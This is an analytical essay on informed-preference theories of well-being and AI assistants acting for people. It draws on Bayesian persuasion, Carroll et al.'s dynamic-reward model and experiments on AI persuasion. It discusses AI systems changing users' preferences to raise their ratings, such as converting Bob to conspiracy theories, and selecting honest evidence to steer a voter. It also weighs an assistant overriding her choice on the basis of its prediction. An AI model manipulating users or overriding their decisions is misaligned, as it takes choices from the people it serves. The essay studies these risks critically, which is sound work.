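In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) called this approach to a person's good "unworkable". He argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil their judgement of another. The voter who has spent a year sleeping at friends' houses rates a shortage differently from the voter who has always had a home. A fully informed self would need both points of view. If she lived the two lives in turn, the order might affect her verdict. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would have to make sense of them all when the memories came back.

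One reply is to let several informed versions of the person vote and bargain in a kind of parliament, an idea suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work. The result depends on which versions are included. Suppose the cap has a 0.6 chance of working and every version of the voter knows it. One has always rented securely and values the status quo at 0.5, one has been homeless and values it at 0.75, and one has bought a flat and values it at 0.8. They reject the cap by two votes to one. If the owner is replaced by a version who has rented a damp flat for ten years and values the status quo at 0.4, they support the cap by two to one. In another comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a reader asks why a vote should settle disagreements within a person when people don't accept it as the final answer to disagreements between them.

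The comment apparently by Yudkowsky also questions whether the adviser must share every point of view. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason for giving it to him. He would rather the adviser judge possible futures by his present values, including the value he now places on satisfying his later desires. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* starts from nearly the opposite principle, that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt about it otherwise is irrelevant.

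Connie Rosati, another philosopher, doubted that the informed self has any authority over the real one. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the objection with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this feels to them. If the woman herself has none, she may not care what her informed self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order it just because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also argued that an informed self who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own to make her prefer either.

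Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. The tactless woman may wish she were kinder, in which case the adviser speaks for something she already cares about. That helps only if she has such an ideal. Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown the adviser to be impossible, and that her arguments apply only to accounts that require full information. An account based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing might avoid them.

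The rent-cap voter needs even less than that, because she lacks only one probability and can learn it without changing how she judges housing. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much more serious for an assistant that tries to predict whether she would be happier in another city, with children, or in another career, because much of what she would learn in those cases would come from experience.

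### Whose decision is it?

A correct prediction can still take a decision away from the person it concerns. Yudkowsky accepts this for everyday life, where he thinks a friend should not act on Fred's volition beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for somebody's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to immensely powerful machines. He doubts that someone would help Fred by giving him a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it because Fred insisted.

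Respecting a person's decisions is also harder when two of them conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it overrides one of her decisions.

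A defender of informed preferences can count making the decision oneself among the outcomes a person cares about. If the voter would give up 0.3 to answer the consultation herself, the assistant should not override her to gain 0.2. Someone who believes the voter has a right to decide will not accept this, because a large enough gain would still justify overriding her. They disagree about whether her say is one good among others or a limit on what the assistant may do for her, and measuring her preferences better won't resolve that.

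### Steering people with honest evidence

An assistant that tells the voter the facts and leaves the decision to her seems to respect both her autonomy and her informed preference, but it still decides which facts to look for. Downs's campaigner won votes by leaving out the bad effects of a government's record. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that a persuader can succeed without hiding anything, even when the listener knows exactly how the persuader gathered the evidence.

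"Bayesian Persuasion" describes a judge who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a defendant is guilty. She gets a utility of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and convicts by assumption. The prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly.

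With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants:

P(points to guilt) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(guilty | points to guilt) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent. She reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't help her, because she gives the right verdict 70% of the time, as she would by acquitting everyone.

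The prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases. Whatever evidence he plans to gather, the judge's belief must average 0.3, since otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would move her. She convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5. If she convicts in a share q of cases, her average belief is at least 0.5q, so q can't exceed 0.6.

The same numbers apply to the rent-cap voter after she has read the study. She gives the cap a 0.3 chance of working and would support it if that chance were at least 0.5. An assistant that favoured the cap could recommend a pilot scheme that always succeeds if the cap would work citywide, and succeeds 3/7 of the time if it wouldn't. It could describe the scheme accurately, report the result truthfully, and win her support 60% of the time, compared with 30% if she had full information. In general, if her belief is p and she values the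 status quo at s, the assistant can win her support with probability at most p/s, provided p is below s. It can therefore steer her choice even though her values stay fixed and everything it tells her is accurate.

Steering of this kind depends on how the listener responds to evidence. The judge's verdict changes abruptly at 0.5, which the prosecutor exploits. The legislator choosing a subsidy for builders adjusts it in proportion to the need she expects. Across the possible results of an honest investigation, her estimate of that need must average to its starting value, so the investigation can't raise the subsidy on average. A lobbyist who only wanted the largest possible subsidy would gain nothing by designing such an investigation.

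The listener must also know what kinds of evidence she might have seen. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a post by an economist on the forum LessWrong, connects the model to worries about persuasive AI. According to the discussion there, defining every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. A listener who can't do this may not discount the evidence correctly, and an adviser might then move her further than the model allows. She could also ask someone with different aims to investigate again.

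### When an AI system changes the person who judges it

The prosecutor sets out to persuade. An AI system may learn to influence people without anyone intending it, because people who have changed give it better ratings. Carroll and colleagues study this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function. In the dynamic version, the reward function R_θ depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges events. An action can change θ as well as the situation:

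T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of reaching situation s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a. The system's total reward then depends on which version of the person does the judging.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first he would rate this at −100 each time, but once converted he would rate it at +100. If showing him nothing counts as 0, the totals over three rounds are:

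| What the system does | Judged by Bob at the start | Judged by Bob at each moment | Judged by Bob at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows him conspiracy theories | −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |
| Never shows him any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A recommender system that maximises clicks over time comes closest to the middle column, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Such a system gets the most clicks by converting Bob.

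Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he was a poet he would hate it. Carroll and colleagues use such cases to compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
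| Final reward | The person at the end | It converts Bob even if it has only one round |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek a poet who hates poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the system | It can't aim to improve on that development, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how she changes | It often allows little except doing nothing |
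| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | It serves clickbait, because it ignores the later loss of trust |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person into another |
| Unambiguous improvement ("ParetoUD") | Every version she could become | Unless all of them prefer the system's help to none, it does nothing |

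Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. Derek's case shows how it could fail even if everyone agreed on which version of him was the right one, since a system that served the ambitious Derek would produce the miserable one. Judging a life by how you feel about it while leading it resembles real-time reward, and a machine that applied this principle directly would have a reason to make people easier to please.

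They also prove that under real-time reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change a person if the change is permanent and predictable and raises her long-run average rating. Suppose a news feed gives a reader 5 units of satisfaction a week. It could change her tastes so that she got 6, with a one-time loss of 50. A system would make this change if it planned two years ahead, but not if it planned only six months ahead. Shorter plans don't remove every bad incentive, though. Clickbait brings immediate reward but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

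Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Their notion of a cognitive state also combines preferences, beliefs and emotions, which makes some disagreements look deeper than they are. In their model, the rent-cap voter can count as two judges who disagree, one before the study and one after it. But the two agree on the value of every housing outcome, so an assistant that stored her utilities separately from her beliefs could serve both. Bob's two selves may also disagree mainly about facts, if he wants conspiracy theories because he thinks they are true and would lose interest on learning that they are false. Derek's two selves, however, could know all the same facts and still disagree about poetry.

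Newer work tries to govern how preferences change instead of choosing one version to serve. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and argue that people form them partly through their interactions with technology. They say an AI system should ensure that a person's values develop coherently, from good information, without manipulation, and in ways she would endorse on reflection. This standard would probably count against converting Bob, but it is less helpful for Derek, who might endorse the change beforehand and regret it afterwards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system tied closely to a user's past preferences will suit her less and less as she and her society change.

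### How much do AI systems move opinions?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people whose views the persuaders tried to change. In the first three, each person rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI system, a human persuader, or a control conversation with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The average shifts, compared with the control group, were:

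| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

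These results build on earlier findings. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences. In their own 2025 research, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving information was an AI's most effective strategy for changing attitudes, and that conversations with more checkable claims changed attitudes more.

The 2026 experiments don't separate changes in belief from changes in value, because their main measure of attitude, agreement with a policy, depends on both. Some evidence points towards changes in belief. People said they learned less from the slowed-down AI, and the number of claims closely predicted how far each kind of persuader moved opinions. But a large number of arguments may also impress people who don't absorb them, and the researchers say their data can't distinguish such explanations. To find out,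 they would have had to measure beliefs and values separately, before and after the conversation.

Even if every change was a change in belief, the new opinions were not necessarily informed preferences. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people seemed largely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but a donor who gave more might have done so because she learned what her money could do or because she came to care more about the children.

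Most of the effects had faded when the researchers asked 2,782 people from the first three experiments for their opinions again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. An assistant that informed people and recorded their wishes straight afterwards would therefore mostly have recorded opinions that didn't last.

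### The cost of each option

Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, including telling him to ask for box B, opening both boxes so he can look, handing him box B, and letting him make his own mistake. The rent-cap voter's assistant has similar options. It can answer the consultation as she would now, tell her what it knows and ask again, or give the answer it predicts she would give with better information.

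Suppose the assistant knows that she believes the cap has a 0.7 chance of working, but is less sure about her values. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she values the status quo at 0.5 and a 40% chance that she values it at 0.2. It has evidence that the cap's true chance is 0.3. If the evidence is wrong, her own figure of 0.7 is right. To keep the sums simple, assume that her answer decides the matter and that she believes whatever the assistant tells her. Her expected loss, compared with the best choice for her, is:

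| What the assistant does | Evidence certainly right | 90% likely to be right | 50% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows her present choice and supports the cap | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Tells her the chance is 0.3, then asks | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Predicts her informed choice and rejects the cap | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Following her present choice protects her from the assistant's mistakes but not from her own. If the cap has a 0.3 chance of success and she values the status quo at 0.5, following her choice lowers her expected utility by 0.2.

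Acting on the prediction saves her time, and it can help when she can't be reached or must decide at once. But it exposes her to the assistant's mistakes about the cap and her values. In this example, overriding her does better than following her only if the assistant is more than 80% sure of its evidence. She may also object to losing her say, and she can't correct the prediction if nobody tells her what happened.

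Telling her and then asking does best in the first two columns, as long as the difference is worth her time and attention. It works because she knows her own values and the assistant doesn't. In the last column, it does no better than leaving her alone because the assistant states as fact something that is as likely to be false as true, so the assistant should also tell her how sure it is.

The table also assumes that the assistant has no incentive to slant the evidence. If its training rewards it for her approval, or its owner favours the cap, it may choose its evidence as the prosecutor does. Even the wording of a question can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which more people favoured a medical treatment when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent.

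Some precautions make it safer for the assistant to inform the voter and then ask her, though each takes more of her time. She can get evidence from a source the assistant didn't choose, and the assistant can ask her again a few weeks later if the decision can wait. It can also say in advance which findings would count against the cap, so she can see whether it looked for them. These precautions aren't worth the trouble for a choice of lunch, and the assistant should usually order what she asked for.
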